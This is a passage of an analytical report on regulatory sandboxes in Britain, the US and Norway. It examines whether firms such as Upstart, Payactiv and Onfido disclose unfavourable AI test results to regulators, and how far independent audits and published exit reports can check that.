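Even where the Principle 11 duty to disclose applies, the FCA must show that the firm was at fault, and private individuals cannot sue for damages over a breach. Principle 11 gives the FCA grounds to punish a firm for hiding a test result, but the FCA must first learn of the result some other way.

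### Why firms say they join

Fahy (2022), in *Regulator Reputation and Stakeholder Participation*, asked firms about their motives. Fahy invited 520 British fintech companies to take part and found others through personal contacts. Thirty-six answered a questionnaire and 21 senior managers gave interviews. Allowing for overlap, they came from 52 firms. Fifteen of the 21 interviewees' firms were in the sandbox or had been through it, and the other six had sought a licence by the ordinary route.

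| Motive | Interviews (of 21) | Questionnaires (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with the law | 13 | 12 |
| Speed and convenience | 13 | 6 |
| Boosting the firm's reputation | 10 | 8 |
| Influencing policy | 0 | 6 |

The most common answer in the questionnaire, from 16 firms, was that they wanted to reduce risks to customers. No interviewee admitted to seeking influence over the FCA's policies, although three wanted a better relationship with it and two wanted to help it make policy. Fahy accepts that managers may have been reluctant to admit to covert lobbying. The questionnaire results are consistent with this, since one firm in six chose influence when no interviewer was present. The two groups were small and only partly overlapped, so the difference could also be due to chance.

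Fahy's most relevant finding for disclosure is that firms that trusted the FCA were more willing to join the sandbox. Participants share a great deal about how their products work, and the FCA can stop a product altogether. Firms that saw the FCA as open to new ideas expected it not to shut them down over what they disclosed. One manager said his firm "wouldn't really have a hesitation" about applying. A few firms thought the FCA's support for innovation was insincere, and they were less keen to join. If mistrustful firms stay away, participants may be franker than the industry as a whole, and the FCA could overestimate how frank other firms would be.

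Trust of this kind removes one motive for hiding bad news, the fear of an unreasonable reaction, but not the wish to impress investors or win a full licence. Fahy asked firms why they applied and what they thought of the regulator, but did not ask what they had withheld or compare their answers with their files. Firms with something to hide also had little reason to answer a researcher's email.

### What admission is worth

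The reputation that firms hoped for is worth money. Cornelli and colleagues found that Britain's sandbox helped young firms raise capital. As Allen recounts, this result fits the view that supervision gives investors better information and more legal certainty, but investors may simply treat admission as a stamp of approval.

Fahy's interviews suggest that firms benefit at least partly from the FCA's stamp of approval. One manager called a place on the published list "absolutely gold" for a start-up. Another described investors who see the FCA's name and conclude that "there must be something to it". According to Fahy's doctoral dissertation, acceptance alone, before any test, sometimes persuaded outsiders that a product's risks were manageable. Acceptance appealed especially to firms whose products needed no licence, since they had no other official process to point to. These firms are also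 the most likely to fall outside Principle 11.

Admission to the sandbox is worth money to a firm, which gives the firm a reason to impress the FCA. The firm continues to benefit even if its test goes badly, because investors can see from the FCA's list that it was admitted but cannot see its final report unless the firm shows it to them. If investors rely on the list alone, firms with good and bad results share the same reputation.

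The FCA tries to discourage firms from using the sandbox as a badge of approval. It tells applicants that it will not endorse their products, and it counts a request for endorsement or "kite-marking" against them. A firm that mainly wants the badge therefore has a reason not to say so. Nearly half of Fahy's interviewees mentioned reputation as a motive, but Fahy did not check what they had written on their application forms, and most firms also had other reasons for applying. A firm that hides its motives can still be fully open about its product.

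### What a regulator learns from volunteers

Even if every firm were fully candid, the sample of volunteers would still be skewed, as Allen warns, and the FCA's figures show how narrow it is. In 2025, 87 per cent of applicants to the sandbox and a related advice service were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. About 31 per cent of applications involved AI. The FCA often rejects products that have become conventional, such as "buy now, pay later" lending, and says it wants more established firms to take part. A regulator that formed its view of AI in finance from these applicants would learn much more about small companies with novel products than about big banks and insurers.

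Allen also warns that a regulator acting as a "cheerleader" (the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern's term) for the firms it has picked may hesitate to share what it knows with regulators running trials of rival firms. The FCA could become a cheerleader, since it counts its firms' success in raising money and reaching the market as its own, and a case officer who helped to design a test may struggle to see what the test leaves out. However, Allen does not show that this danger has distorted the FCA's judgement. Fahy's interviewees mostly described the FCA as objective, and said that a supportive regulator could still criticise or punish them. Their opinion is only weak evidence, since a firm may not notice, or mind, that its regulator has adopted its point of view.

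The Canadian law professor Doug Sarro gives a more concrete warning in *Sandbox Fictions*, a study of crypto-trading platforms that Allen summarises. Canadian provincial regulators admitted the platforms to a sandbox and kept supervising them on special terms long after they had nominally left. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional securities markets, or after it had caused enough harm to attract public attention. They could fail to act on a new risk even if the platforms had disclosed everything, because they might not recognise its importance. A firm that wants to mislead could also take advantage of this by reporting the familiar risks in full and omitting the new ones, which the regulator may not know to ask about.

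Defenders of sandboxes reply that regulators would know even less without them. Ahern's *Regulatory Lag, Regulatory Friction and Regulatory Transition as FinTech Disenablers* supports the model and calls it "mutually beneficial" for firms and regulators. A firm that stays out can work under another company's licence, adjust its product to avoid the rules, or launch and take the legal risk, and the FCA may see little of it until later. The FCA can question a firm in the sandbox before it reaches the mass market. In 2017 the FCA reported that it sometimes asked sandbox applicants for information it would not normally need for a licence. Fahy's dissertation found no sign that the risk assessment was more superficial than in other licensing procedures, and most firms called it quite demanding.

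This reply is partly persuasive. Close contact narrows the gap between what the firm and the regulator know, if the officials are capable enough to use it. Some of Fahy's interviewees said that later cohorts had dealt with more junior officers, who knew less law and had less authority to decide. Six of the 21 mentioned gaps in the FCA's technical knowledge. When a firm understands the product far better than the officer does, close contact could also give the firm more influence over what the officer notices.

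### Whether firms withhold anything

Neither the FCA nor Fahy reports a participant concealing an unfavourable result. This is only weak evidence that concealment is rare, because neither used a method likely to uncover it. The FCA summarised what firms had told it and what its staff had seen, and Fahy recorded what managers were willing to say about their motives. The evidence shows that firms can select what the FCA sees and that they can gain financially from making a good impression, but not how often they disclose selectively.

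The FCA is better placed than any outside researcher to find out whether firms disclose selectively, because it holds their final reports and still supervises many of them. When a fault appears after launch, it could check whether the final report mentioned it and, if not, whether the firm's test records show that staff already knew. It could also ask a random sample of participants for every test they ran before applying. If a fault is missing from both the report and the records, the firm may not have known about it, or it may have deliberately avoided the test that would have found it.

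## The US consumer finance bureau, Upstart and Payactiv

The FCA does not publish what sandbox firms tell it, so outsiders cannot compare a firm's account of its product with anyone else's. They can do so in only a few cases, including that of the American company Upstart. From 2017 to 2022, Upstart reported its own test results to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that polices consumer lending, and from December 2020 it also let an independent law firm test its lending model. Upstart's results showed more people getting cheaper loans and no racial gaps that needed a closer look, but the law firm found that the model approved Black applicants markedly less often than white ones.

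### The first no-action letter

Upstart's partner banks use its AI model to decide whether to lend to an applicant, and at what interest rate. The model uses credit scores and income, as well as less common information such as education and work history. In 2021 the banks made 1.3 million loans through it, worth $11.8 billion, according to the CFPB.

Lenders take a legal risk when they use education data, because the racial mix of students differs greatly between American colleges. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from treating applicants differently because of race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. A lender can break this rule by using a "close proxy", a variable that helps the model mainly because it stands in for one of those characteristics. A neutral-looking model can also be unlawful if it harms one group more than others and a less discriminatory model would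 serve the lender's business needs reasonably well.

It was unclear how these rules applied to a model like Upstart's, so the company asked the bureau for reassurance. In September 2017 the bureau sent Upstart its first no-action letter, in which staff stated that they had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Act. In return, Upstart agreed to report regularly on its applicants, its lending decisions and its effect on people who struggle to get credit. The bureau hoped to learn from the reports how unconventional data affects lending in practice.

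The bureau relied on Upstart's own description of its model. The CFPB (2017) made the assurance in its letter depend on the facts in Upstart's application and in a confidential compliance plan. If those facts proved materially inaccurate, the letter would no longer apply and staff could pursue Upstart for past conduct. This gave Upstart a strong reason not to lie, but did much less to discourage it from choosing accurate but flattering evidence. Staff expressly declined to vouch for Upstart's interpretation of its data.

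Upstart's application already contained a comparison that favoured its model. According to Relman Colfax, the law firm that later monitored the company, Upstart took a sample of its borrowers and calculated that a hypothetical traditional model would have charged them 23.4 per cent on average, compared with 16.7 per cent under its own model. But the sample included only people who had taken an Upstart loan, and people with a better offer from another lender had probably accepted it, so the saving for a typical applicant may have been smaller.

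The public version of the application did not break these results down by race or sex. Upstart gave the bureau its tests for discriminatory effects in confidence, and said publicly that it believed they showed nothing unlawful. Because the bureau had information the public did not, gaps in the public version do not by themselves show that Upstart hid anything from the bureau.

### The 2019 results and who vouched for them

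In August 2019 the bureau published highlights from Upstart's reports in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model, and the average annual percentage rate on approved loans was 16 per cent lower. Approvals rose by between 23 and 29 per cent in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. People with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660, were about twice as likely to get a loan. For minority, female and older applicants, Upstart's results showed "no disparities that require further fair lending analysis under the compliance plan".

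Upstart ran the simulations behind all these figures, and the bureau stated that it had not separately replicated them. Upstart also built the "traditional model" itself rather than using a real bank's. In its application for a second letter, Upstart (2020) explained that it built such models from its own approximation of the variables used in simple lending rules, plus a few others such as monthly income and loan size. It also ran the checks meant to ensure that the traditional model was not discriminatory. A real competitor's model might have done better or worse than this benchmark.

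The test for discrimination used the same benchmark, measuring whether Upstart's model produced greater disparities than the traditional one. Suppose a traditional model approves 50 of every 100 white applicants and 40 of every 100 Black applicants. If Upstart's model approves 27 per cent more of each group, the numbers rise to 63.5 and 50.8. Black applicants are still approved at 80 per cent of the white rate, so by that measure the disparity has not grown, but the difference between the groups has widened from 10 to 12.7 in every 100. A test of Upstart's model alone would flag the same 80 per cent ratio.

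Relman Colfax later objected on principle to testing a new model against a traditional one. Traditional credit scores already produce racial disparities, and the firm argued that lenders should not treat older models as "grandfathered benchmarks for fairness". The comparison is still useful because applicants benefit when the new model approves them and the old one would have rejected them, but it cannot show whether the new model is as fair as it could be.

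The bureau repeatedly described the figures as results that the company had provided, and it added that its post was not an endorsement. On the same day, Upstart announced that, "according to the CFPB", its AI model approved 27 per cent more borrowers than "traditional lending models". It also wrote that the bureau had "recognized" the rise in approvals for people with middling scores. Upstart thus attributed to the bureau a result that Upstart itself had calculated and reported. It also referred to "traditional lending models" in general, although the comparison was with a single hypothetical model.

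Upstart's announcement did not mention that the company had run the simulations itself. This matters because a bank deciding whether to become a partner would give more weight to a regulator's measurement than to a sales claim, just as investors valued a place on the FCA's list. Upstart did not invent any figures, however, and it linked to the bureau's post, where readers could find the caveats. The bureau had also given the figures some authority by publishing them on its website without checking them.

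### Relman Colfax's tests

Outside pressure led to the independent tests. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published quotes from Upstart's website for otherwise identical applicants who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student debt. A graduate of the historically Black Howard University would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that changes in its model and in the credit report used for the quotes explained about half of the price differences. It also pointed out that the group had requested 26 quotes, and that the Howard graduate's quote was better than roughly half of them. The group had chosen three of the 26 to publish, although it maintained that the others were consistent with its findings.

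Upstart disclosed, in response to questions from senators, that it sorted colleges into categories by the average admission-test scores of their incoming students. More than 95 per cent of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half. The bureau's 2019 post had mentioned education data but not this method of sorting. The bureau may have known about it from Upstart's confidential reports, so the omission does not show that Upstart kept it from officials. Upstart stopped using the test scores in 2020 and switched to graduates' average incomes, which it adjusted so that colleges whose students came mostly from one minority group ranked equally, on average, with the rest.

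On 30 November 2020 the bureau granted a second no-action letter, with a plan that required more testing and reporting. The next day Upstart signed an agreement with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax monitor its lending. Under the agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), the monitor chose the tests after consulting the parties and reviewing Upstart's data. For the bureau, Upstart had run the tests itself under a plan negotiated with staff. Upstart itself had to sign the contract with the monitor, though, and an auditor that depends on the audited company for its fee may go easy on it.

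Relman Colfax and its statistical consultants first looked for close proxies by building simpler models from Upstart's variables and checking how well these could predict an applicant's race, sex or age. The variables predicted race poorly but were much better at identifying applicants aged 62 or over (Relman Colfax, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model*, 2022). On a scale from 0 to 1, the accuracy score for age rose from 0.06 with no variables to 0.56 with all of them.

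A variable that predicts age may also predict credit risk independently of age. To test for this, the monitor trained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers. A variable that only revealed age would be nearly useless within a single age group. The suspect variables still improved the predictions, so the monitor concluded that they were probably not acting solely as proxies for age. Its method could not rule out proxies altogether, because a machine-learning model can use several harmless variables in a combination that tracks race or age.

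The monitor then divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, such as white applicants, and treated any ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to investigate. The ratio for women was below parity but stayed above 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and again in later data, although the most recent figures, for early 2022, came from Upstart. Relman Colfax left many exact results out of its public report to protect commercial information, so the report shows that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 but not by how much.

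Under the monitor's method, a low ratio meant only that someone should look for a fairer model that worked about as well. It does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the monitor did not adjust for legitimate differences in creditworthiness. In the monitor's experience, other lenders' models often show a gap of this size for at least one group. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quotes Upstart's reply that such gaps are "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities".

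Differences in interest rates were smaller. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher rates on average, but none of these gaps reached the monitor's threshold. When the monitorship ended, Upstart (2024) announced on its investor website that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities", although the monitor had found some and judged them too small to pursue.

### The dispute over a fairer model

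The monitor, Relman Colfax, tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and settings and found alternative models that narrowed the approval gap. It focused on two of them. Model 4 helped Black applicants more than Model 2 did but predicted loan performance less accurately. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished, which made the comparison out of date. The monitor instead recommended its method for future updates. Upstart updated its model routinely, with nine major versions released by 2020, and the monitor did not suggest that this update was meant to avoid its findings.

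Upstart refused to adopt one part of that method, the rule for deciding how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. Upstart tests a model by splitting its past borrowers into groups, training the model on all but one group and measuring its errors on the group left out. The monitor used the variation in errors between groups to calculate that the model's average error could easily be 10 points higher or lower with different borrowers. It reasoned that Upstart already accepted this much uncertainty whenever it launched a model, so an alternative within 10 points should be acceptable. Model 2 qualified because it was only 4.8 points worse than Upstart's model, while Model 4 was 15.3 points worse and did not qualify.

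Upstart preferred to compare the two models directly on the same borrowers. If one group of borrowers is unusually hard to predict and adds 10 points to both models' errors, the alternative model is still about five points worse. A direct comparison detects that gap, but the monitor's method does not distinguish it from noise. Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate. The monitor replied that a difference can be real and still too small to matter to the business.

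Its evidence for this was suggestive. In one experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse on borrowers from the period used to build it, but only 0.4 points worse on loans made afterwards. But the experiment used a simplified version of Upstart's model, and some information from the later loans had leaked into the design of the fairer model. In a separate check, Model 2 predicted defaults as well as Upstart's model.

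Upstart earns a fee on each loan, and under Model 2 applicants would have accepted 3.7 per cent more offers. But the banks and investors who fund the loans would have expected about 3.6 per cent less profit. That estimate assumed that Upstart's existing model predicted borrowers' behaviour perfectly, which the monitor knew was untrue. Upstart argued that even small losses of accuracy mattered more to it than to an ordinary bank, because it depends on outside funders who could take their money elsewhere.

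Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that Upstart's standard could make testing pointless. Developers tune a model to score as well as possible on their chosen measure, so nearly any alternative will score slightly worse. A company that insists on equal accuracy will therefore rarely adopt a fairer model, however elaborate its search. Some lenders accept a drop of up to 5 per cent in their accuracy measure. But the monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, because no court or agency had set a threshold.

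According to Relman Colfax's first report, Upstart had agreed at the start to adopt the monitor's recommendations, which were to include fairer alternatives "that maintain the model’s predictiveness". The two sides never agreed on how much accuracy a model could lose and still count as maintaining its predictiveness. Upstart adopted nearly everything else, including the 0.90 threshold and fuller testing before each update. Citing cost, it planned to use a newer technique for finding fairer models mainly when the approval ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not verify how well that technique worked.

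### Why the two sets of results differ

Upstart's reporting to the bureau and the independent test measured different things, so the evidence does not show that Upstart shared favourable results with the bureau and hid unfavourable ones until the tester found them.

| | Results the bureau published in 2019 | Relman Colfax's approval tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | Upstart | The monitor, with some figures from Upstart |
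| Comparison | A hypothetical traditional model | Approval rates of different groups under Upstart's own model |
| Applicants | 2018 for the 27 per cent figure | Early 2021 to early 2022 |
| What would raise an alarm | Wider gaps than under the traditional model | An approval ratio below 0.90 |
| Finding | No disparity that needed further analysis | A disparity for Black applicants, and probably a fairer model |

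Upstart's later figures show how both findings can be true. Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, reported in a submission to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, that the company's 2023 model approved 101 per cent more applicants than a traditional model, and 116 per cent more Black applicants. If the traditional model approved Black applicants at 80 per cent of the overall rate, Upstart's model would raise that to about 86 per cent. That would be an improvement, but the monitor's kind of test could still flag the remaining gap.

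The model also changed between the two exercises. Upstart had stopped using admission-test scores by the time the monitor began, so the monitor tested a version without one of the model's most criticised features. Nobody has published a test that applies the monitor's method to the version Upstart described to the bureau in 2019.

Bureau staff had agreed to the compliance plan under which Upstart compared its model with a traditional one. Upstart also sent the bureau confidential results each quarter, and the bureau could ask for the underlying data. Those files may well have contained simple approval rates by race. Showing that Upstart withheld the gap in those rates would require evidence that Upstart had calculated it, that the bureau did not receive it, and that the plan or a question from staff called for it. No such evidence has come to light.

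The case shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. The published results were favourable partly because they compared the model with a traditional one, and readers could not see how it would fare in a different comparison. The bureau could have reduced this problem with little effort by publishing each group's approval rate alongside the improvement over the traditional model.

Upstart's openness to the monitor also suggests that it was not simply hiding information. It gave outsiders access to its data and modelling techniques, knowing that they would publish some of what they found. Relman Colfax doubted that many other companies would have done so. Protecting Upstart's secrets made the work much slower than an internal review would have been. Seven further reports were originally due by October 2023, but the monitor published only three, the last in March 2024. The public knows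 about Upstart's approval gap, but not about those of many lenders with similar models, largely because Upstart allowed the outside review.

### Leaving before a review

The second no-action letter required Upstart to notify the bureau before making significant changes to its model. On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the bureau it intended to add many new variables. The bureau asked for more time to study them. On 27 May Upstart applied to shorten the letter's three-year term to 18 months, which would have ended the letter three days later, as Banking Dive reported. The bureau treated this as a request to terminate the letter and did so on 8 June.

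Upstart told the bureau that credit markets were changing fast and that it needed to adjust its model promptly, according to Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws* (2022). In a public statement, Upstart also cited the bureau's changed priorities. The bureau had announced in May that it would put less emphasis on arrangements with individual companies. It had also called its no-action letters and sandbox ineffective. Upstart promised to keep testing every update for fairness before using it.

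A firm's departure shortly before an official review gives a regulator some reason to suspect bad news, but that reason is weak in Upstart's case. Upstart had told the bureau about the new variables, so the bureau knew what it would be unable to examine. By leaving, Upstart also gave up its protection from enforcement, which it would have had good reason to keep if it expected its new model to fail a fairness test. It stayed under Relman Colfax's monitorship for almost two more years. The bureau still lost its chance to check the changes before they affected borrowers. The monitor's published results are no substitute for that check, because they concern a version that Upstart had since replaced.

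When the bureau terminated Upstart's no-action letter, nearly five years after issuing the first one, it said that it "has not performed the analysis necessary to conclude" whether the model broke the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). The bureau added that the public might take the letter as a finding of compliance, so keeping it in force responsibly would require closer monitoring and more staff time. It agreed with Upstart that such a review would have prevented quick changes.

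Payactiv, a company that lets employees draw earned wages before payday, left the bureau's sandbox a few weeks later. In December 2020 the bureau had confirmed that Payactiv's product was not "credit" under the Truth in Lending Act, which shielded the company from liability under that law. On 3 June 2022 the bureau warned Payactiv that it was considering ending this approval because the company had wrongly suggested in public that the bureau endorsed its products. On 21 June Payactiv gave notice that it planned to change its fees, then asked to leave.

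According to the CFPB, Payactiv wanted to make these changes "quickly and flexibly". Consumer Finance Monitor reports that, according to the order, Payactiv had said it wanted to make material changes without the bureau's review. The changes bore on whether its wage advances counted as credit, a question the bureau had settled in Payactiv's favour. The answer can depend on what the employee pays for the advance, and the approval covered only the existing fees. Payactiv may also have wanted to leave before the bureau could expel it. The bureau published both the warning and the company's stated reason, and the order of events fits either motive.

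Both companies told the bureau they were about to change their products, then left before it could assess the changes. Payactiv could end its participation at any time, and within two weeks the bureau granted Upstart's request to leave. A regulator in that position can review a change only if the firm would rather wait for the review than give up its legal protection.

A regulator also needs staff to review companies' results. In a staffing plan filed in court in March 2026, the CFPB (2026) proposed to keep 556 of its 1,174 staff. Its supervision division, which examines lenders, would shrink from 350 people to 77. The bureau would then have even less capacity to replicate a company's results than in 2019, when it published Upstart's figures without checking them.

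## Data-protection sandboxes in the United Kingdom and Norway

Upstart chose to let outsiders publish findings about its model, whereas the British and Norwegian data-protection authorities routinely publish exit reports on the projects they have advised in their sandboxes. These reports give the public a regulator's account of a product as well as the firm's.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) admitted its first sandbox projects in 2019. Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, borrowed much of the British method when it set up a sandbox for AI in autumn 2020. Datatilsynet enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations may use information about people, and the ICO enforces the British version. Participants get free advice on how to build a product lawfully, but they must still obey the law.

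### Entry, questions and the duty to disclose

The ICO chose its first ten projects from 64 applications, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric travel and reducing algorithmic bias among projects chosen*. It looked for innovative uses of personal data that would benefit the public and raised hard legal questions, as the ICO's *Sandbox beta review* explains. Datatilsynet used similar criteria and favoured questions whose answers would help other organisations. It received 63 applications in its first four rounds and accepted about one in five, according to *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (2023), which it commissioned from the consultancy Agenda Kaupang.

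| | ICO | Datatilsynet |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Organisations with a product that is not yet launched or is about to grow substantially | Public and private bodies with an AI project; since 2023, other digital projects too |
| Usual length | Up to 12 months | Three to six months |
| Who sets the questions | Both sides agree a plan, and the ICO can add to it | Both sides agree a plan |
| Protection from enforcement | Action is unlikely after an inadvertent breach, on certain conditions | No intention to take corrective measures during the project |
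| Who controls the exit report | The ICO, after hearing the participant's comments | Datatilsynet as a rule, but the participant in some recent projects |

A firm that knows it is breaking the law has little reason to apply, because it has no open legal question. Once admitted, a firm can also steer the plan away from an awkward subject. The regulator can object only if it knows enough about the product to notice the omission.

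The ICO tries to reduce that risk by contract. Its *Sandbox terms and conditions* require participants to be open about their product before, during and after taking part. They must immediately report anything they believe would affect the ICO's position, and the ICO can expel them for consciously withholding something they should reasonably have disclosed. Every participant signs these terms, including any unlicensed start-up that the FCA's Principle 11 does not bind. Agenda Kaupang describes no comparable duty in Norway.

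The British duty covers only what the firm knows, and the terms do not require the firm to list the tests it has run. The ICO warns participants that its advice relies on the information they share and is not a full examination or audit. Norway's Datatilsynet has no test platform, so it also depends largely on what participants tell it.

### What happens to a firm that reveals a breach

Regulatory comfort is a regulator's assurance about how it will treat a participant that breaks the rules. The ICO promises that an inadvertent breach during product development or testing in the sandbox will not immediately lead to enforcement. It considers action unlikely if the firm tried to identify and reduce risks, reported the breach at once, followed the ICO's advice, stopped the offending use of data and dealt with any remaining concerns. Firms must still report serious data breaches within 72 hours,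 according to the ICO's *During the Sandbox*. When a participant leaves, the ICO may also issue a statement of regulatory comfort if it considers one appropriate, according to its *Early exit strategy*.

A firm can lose this protection if it conceals information. The ICO is more likely to take action if it later investigates the product and learns that the firm withheld information that would have made a material difference. A firm in the sandbox may therefore end up worse off by hiding a problem than by admitting it.

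But the promise of leniency doesn't cover everything a participant must disclose. Suppose a company realises during a workshop that it collected its training photographs unlawfully two years earlier. It must tell the ICO, yet the assurance covers only breaches during the sandbox period. A similar problem arises outside the product being tested. The sandbox team does not look for faults in the rest of the organisation, but if it comes across a reportable breach there, it tells the participant to report it in the normal way, according to Wedlake Bell's *The Regulatory Sandbox*. A cautious company lawyer might well advise colleagues to limit what they discuss with the sandbox team.

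Datatilsynet's assurance is simpler. Participants get no exemption from the law, but the authority does not intend to impose corrective measures while they take part, Dresner and Linkomies report in *Norway's DPA encourages and invites sandbox applications*. Datatilsynet gives no such assurance for the period afterwards. Its annual report for 2023 mentioned a large inspection of NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, which had finished a sandbox project two years earlier. Neither authority's assurance is as firm as the EU AI Act's protection from administrative fines.

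### Who writes the exit report

The ICO invites participants to comment on a draft of the exit report, but it decides what to publish and when, even if a participant leaves early. Participants can mark information as confidential if they give reasons. They may not tell customers or the press that they are in the sandbox without the ICO's consent, and they may not suggest that the ICO has approved their product. These rules make it harder for firms to use admission to gain credibility, a benefit that some of the FCA's participants valued highly.

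In Norway, Datatilsynet and the participant begin writing the report during the workshops. Datatilsynet then approves the final text after consulting an outside reference group. Several participants complained that approval took too long, and Datatilsynet agreed. Agenda Kaupang also asked how Datatilsynet should balance helping innovators with supervising them when it writes these reports. A later evaluation of the whole authority by DFØ, a Norwegian government agency, refers to the same tension in its title, *Både vaktbikkje og førerhund?* (2024), roughly "Both watchdog and guide dog?"

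More recently, some participants have written the final report themselves. Datatilsynet and Norway's Financial Supervisory Authority jointly advised Eika, an alliance of banks that wanted to share data to fight money laundering. Datatilsynet states that Eika and the consultancy KPMG prepared the report, which draws on the two authorities' guidance. Datatilsynet also notes that the insurance body Finans Norge Forsikringsdrift wrote up its own project on a channel for tips about fraud. A participant that writes the report can give the most space to the advice it liked. The authorities know what they said and can object to a distortion, but readers cannot easily tell whether the report understates the authorities' doubts.

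### Onfido and Heathrow

Onfido verifies people's identities for banks and other businesses by comparing a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The company recognised that its software probably did not work equally well on all faces, and it joined the ICO's sandbox in July 2019 to make sure its research into this bias was lawful. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020) lists five agreed objectives: to label images by facial characteristics, measure how well the software performed for each group, try ways of reducing the gaps, measure again on a different set of images, and keep monitoring afterwards.

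The ICO's conclusions concerned data-protection law. It decided that Onfido was a "controller" when it used customers' images to improve its software, and was therefore itself legally responsible for that use. It considered labels relating to race or ethnicity to be specially protected data, but thought Onfido could probably use them under an exception for promoting equal treatment. It also judged that Onfido had made a substantial effort to inform people, and identified no further steps for it to take.

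These findings mostly suited Onfido, although controller status brings obligations that many firms would rather avoid. One Norwegian participant told Agenda Kaupang that its sandbox project had helped it choose a technical design that kept its role under the GDPR from growing too large.

In its summary, the ICO states that Onfido's results on bias "appear successful" and refers readers to a paper the company published in February 2020. Onfido's own researchers devised the labels and ran the tests, so they made the choices that can determine how large a bias looks, such as which groups to compare. The agreed plan limited this freedom by requiring a second measurement on different images, which was useful because software can improve on familiar images without getting better at recognising new faces.

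Others described the report in stronger terms than the ICO had used. Biometric Update, a trade publication, ran the headline *Onfido’s use of biometric data for bias research meets legal requirements*, which dropped the ICO's repeated "likely" and "appears". In a post, Onfido wrote that the report summarised the ICO's conclusions on data-protection issues "to ensure that our facial recognition technology is fair and inclusive". A customer could easily think this meant the ICO had found the technology fair, when the ICO had mainly advised on whether the research was lawful.

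Heathrow Airport wanted to use facial recognition at bag drops and boarding gates. Its sandbox plan dated from September 2019, and on 11 March 2020 the airport and the ICO agreed to end its participation. According to the ICO's *Heathrow Airport Ltd Regulatory Sandbox Final Report*, Heathrow still had to work with airlines and technology suppliers to design a process that complied with the GDPR. The ICO published the report on 23 July 2020 (Slaughter and May, *ICO signals an extended runway for Heathrow's facial recognition plans*).

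The public could therefore see that Heathrow had left without a finished design. Its early exit is only weak evidence that it was hiding bad news, because the pandemic was delaying other participants around the same time.

### NAV's sick-leave model

NAV wanted to predict which people on sick leave would still need help two months later. It suspected that its advisers, employers and doctors were spending time on unnecessary meetings, and hoped to use a machine-learning model to identify which ones to skip. According to NAV, the sandbox project ran from spring to autumn 2021. The cover of Datatilsynet's *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022) lists legal basis, fairness and explainability as its three themes, but not whether the predictions were accurate enough to save any meetings.

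Datatilsynet found that NAV could legally use such a model to support its decisions, but that it was uncertain whether the law allowed NAV to use people's data to develop it. In its online summary, *NAV*, Datatilsynet wrote that NAV would need a clear and explicit basis in legislation to develop the model further. Datatilsynet also described a conflict between privacy and fairness, because checking a model for discrimination can require personal data that the model itself does not use.

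Datatilsynet published this conclusion in Norwegian and English, although it was unfavourable to NAV's plans. That counts against the suspicion that the sandbox exists only to make participants look good, but it is weaker evidence about private firms. NAV is a public agency with no investors to reassure, and the problem was legislation written without machine learning in mind. The report could help NAV argue for a new law, while a start-up that received the same answer might lose its next round of funding.

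### What participants told the evaluators

Agenda Kaupang conducted 25 interviews or conversations for its 2023 evaluation. Six were with project participants, two with Datatilsynet's staff and managers, four with the ministries that paid for the sandbox, and 13 with outside experts and others who knew the field. The evaluators also read project documents and asked legal and technical specialists to review the exit reports.

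All the participants were positive about what they had learned, and several valued having a critical partner who asked why they had chosen one approach over another. But the interview guide asked about the application, the cooperation and the benefits, not about withholding information or fear of disclosure. Participants also had some reason to be polite about Datatilsynet, since it still supervised them and had commissioned the study, and only ten projects had finished.

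One participant said that larger organisations could be wary of talking to Datatilsynet. Outside experts said that some technology companies avoid projects with personal data altogether because they see them as risky. This suggests that fear keeps some organisations out of the sandbox, although one person's remark is not enough to estimate how many. Applications fell from 25 in the first round to six in the fourth, but Datatilsynet and the evaluators attributed this mainly to less publicity.

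Little evidence suggests that participants brought only easy questions. Many early applicants asked whether they had any legal basis for using the data, and a "no" could have ended their projects. A participant from a large organisation said its project had been ambitious and had got 80 to 90 per cent of the way. Another said that developing its product without Datatilsynet's advice would have been very risky because the law was unclear. Still, a firm can ask a hard legal question and leave out an embarrassing fact, such as a high error rate for one group of patients.

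Datatilsynet might not have noticed such an omission. The evaluators found that it had limited technical expertise and knew less than some participants. When a project had strong technical expertise, the participants had usually brought it. The specialist who reviewed the exit reports from a technical perspective found some solid and others superficial.

No study appears to have measured withholding in either sandbox. The exit reports allow a partial check, because readers can compare what the regulator and the firm agreed to examine with what they concluded. Datatilsynet makes this easier by publishing project plans as well as final reports. If a plan includes discrimination and the report barely covers it, the regulator or the firm should be able to explain why. Plans can change for good reasons, though. During Onfido's project, the ICO and the company added several legal questions that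 neither had foreseen. If a fault comes to light years later, outsiders can also check whether the public report mentioned it.

### The price of candour

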